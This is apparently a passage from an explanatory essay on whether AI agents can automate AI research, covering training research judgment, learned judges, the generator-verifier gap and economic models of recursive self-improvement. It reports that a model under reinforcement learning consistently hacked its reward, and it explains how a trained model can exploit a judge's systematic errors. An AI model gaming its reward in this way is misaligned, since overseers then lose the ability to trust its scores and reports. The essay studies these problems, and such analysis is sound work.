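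AI companies have the strongest reasons to believe that the gap will close. OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives no date but argues that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It argues that this trend, with enough computing power, points to a system that can design its own successor. Such a system is not inevitable, it adds, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

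The argument from the trend is reasonable, because delegation has grown quickly and the companies can see work that outsiders can't. But most of the work that agents now do well is engineering. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic also cites Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" coding sessions, which would be more relevant evidence. However, those sessions were judged by a language model, which is unreliable for open-ended work. A target date is also only a plan, and it may be wrong even if the company believes it.

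### Can training teach research judgment?

Training can improve one part of research judgment, predicting which of two ideas will score higher. In two studies, training on past pairs of ideas brought accuracy to about 77 percent.

Even here, the training was difficult. Mule and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for the correct choice and for proper formatting. The model consistently hacked the reward and left its reasoning incomplete. They solved this by first fine-tuning the model on a small set of written explanations that compared two ideas, so that it learned the style of a scientific argument. Training may be more difficult still for harder kinds of judgment, where a program can't check whether the choice is correct.

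*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to proposing experiments. Running every proposal would be far too expensive, because each one requires training a model, so the system replaces most of the runs with predictions:

1. It collects a starting set of real experiments and their measured gains.
2. The model in training sees a task and a history of earlier experiments, and proposes the next one.
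3. A *research world model*, a language model that predicts the outcomes of experiments, estimates how much the proposal would help. This takes one call to a language model instead of a training run.
4. Reinforcement learning uses these estimates to reward better proposals.

The system can also assemble new histories from its stored records, so the model can practise at many more points in a project than the original experiments alone would allow. This addresses the training gap directly, because the model practises choosing an experiment based on earlier ones. But the reward is still a predicted gain on a metric, and a model could become very good at earning it without learning to judge whether a question is worth asking or whether an experiment answers it.

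Other projects, such as *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) and *TIGER* (2026), try to teach models that broader sense, which researchers often call *taste*. *TIGER* aims to learn from researchers' taste to generate tailored ideas. Taste is a harder target than a benchmark gain because researchers disagree about it. About half of the papers that one NeurIPS committee accepted would have been rejected by another. A model that learns the preferences of particular researchers may also learn their fashions and blind spots.

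### The generator-verifier gap

A model has a *generator-verifier gap* when it can criticise work better than it can produce it. Kirgis and colleagues think their runs show this gap. The AI reviewers raised many of the experts' main objections, but the agents, running on similar models, could not produce better research that addressed them.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, and no program can score open-ended research. If a model can recognise good research before it can produce any, its judgments could serve as the reward, and the model could learn to produce research that meets its own standard.

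For this to work, the judge has to detect small differences in quality, even between bad papers. The referee in the tabular run gave every version of the paper 4 out of 10. Under GRPO, which rewards an answer only for beating its group's average, identical scores would teach the model nothing, even if every rejection was correct. The referees in the shadow evaluations were also too generous, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

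A judge that does give different scores can still mislead. Suppose the true quality of a model's proposals has a spread of 1, and the judge's random errors have a spread of 2. The judge's scores then have a spread of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. If the judge picks the best of 16 proposals, the winner's score and its true quality are on average:

apparent lead = 1.77 × 2.24 = 3.96

true lead = 3.96 × 1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.79

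The winner is better than average, but four fifths of its lead in the judge's scores is error. Anyone who watched only those scores would think progress was five times as fast as it was.

Systematic errors do more harm than random ones because the model being trained can learn to exploit them. A research world model is also vulnerable to this because its records describe the experiments that researchers ran at the start. Its predictions are likely to become less reliable as new proposals move further from those records. Running a random sample of the proposals for real and adding the results to the records would reveal the problem and partly correct it.

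### Does AI progress need open-ended research?

The dispute about causes may matter less than it seems if AI can improve mainly through tasks that have a score. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give this argument a precise form. They model a loop in which AI helps to find better algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. Progress speeds up by itself, without more researchers or computing power, if

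a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1 percent:

- a: how much the rate of new discoveries responds to the algorithms already found, which is low if discoveries get harder to make
- b: how much the rate of new discoveries responds to AI capability
- c: how much AI capability responds to better algorithms

They split capability into two kinds. *Narrow* capabilities help improve algorithms, and *broad* ones help produce things of value in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition, so agents could speed up the search for algorithms while remaining poor at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this acceleration might cover tasks that are easy to verify, including much of mathematics and coding, and might later extend to harder ones.

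The model's rough calibration suggests that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. The model measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks. It assumes that algorithmic progress grows about as fast as research effort, so the return to research effort is about 1, and that c is about 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, one more point on the index must then raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. But the 9 percent figure seems to be rising, and both numbers rest on uncertain data, so the model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

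*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a different model, also finds that self-amplifying progress need not begin at any particular level of capability. If that is right, we can ask how strong the self-improvement loop is without first settling whether agents have general intelligence. According to the same paper, fast progress can also happen without self-amplification, so rapid gains on scored tasks wouldn't prove that progress is self-amplifying.

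The main reply is that the parts of research without a score could hold back the rest. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing a "lack of taste" as one reason human labour might remain a bottleneck. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using one unit of computing power, and agents can improve only one of them. If they cut its computing needs by a factor of 100, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, which nearly doubles efficiency. Cutting them by another factor of 100 saves less than 1 percent more. The result is a growth spurt that ends unless agents learn to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where checking takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

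It's unclear how tight this bottleneck is. In a July note from METR (2026), two of the co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, write that the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Kirgis and colleagues also accept that the skills they tested may not be on the critical path to faster AI progress.

Agents also need judgment on tasks that a program can score. The two agents in InnovationEval had clear metrics and a large computing budget, but without access to the human method's paper, the better one achieved at most about a third of that method's gain. If much of AI progress depends on inventing methods of that kind, poor judgment will slow agents down even on these tasks.
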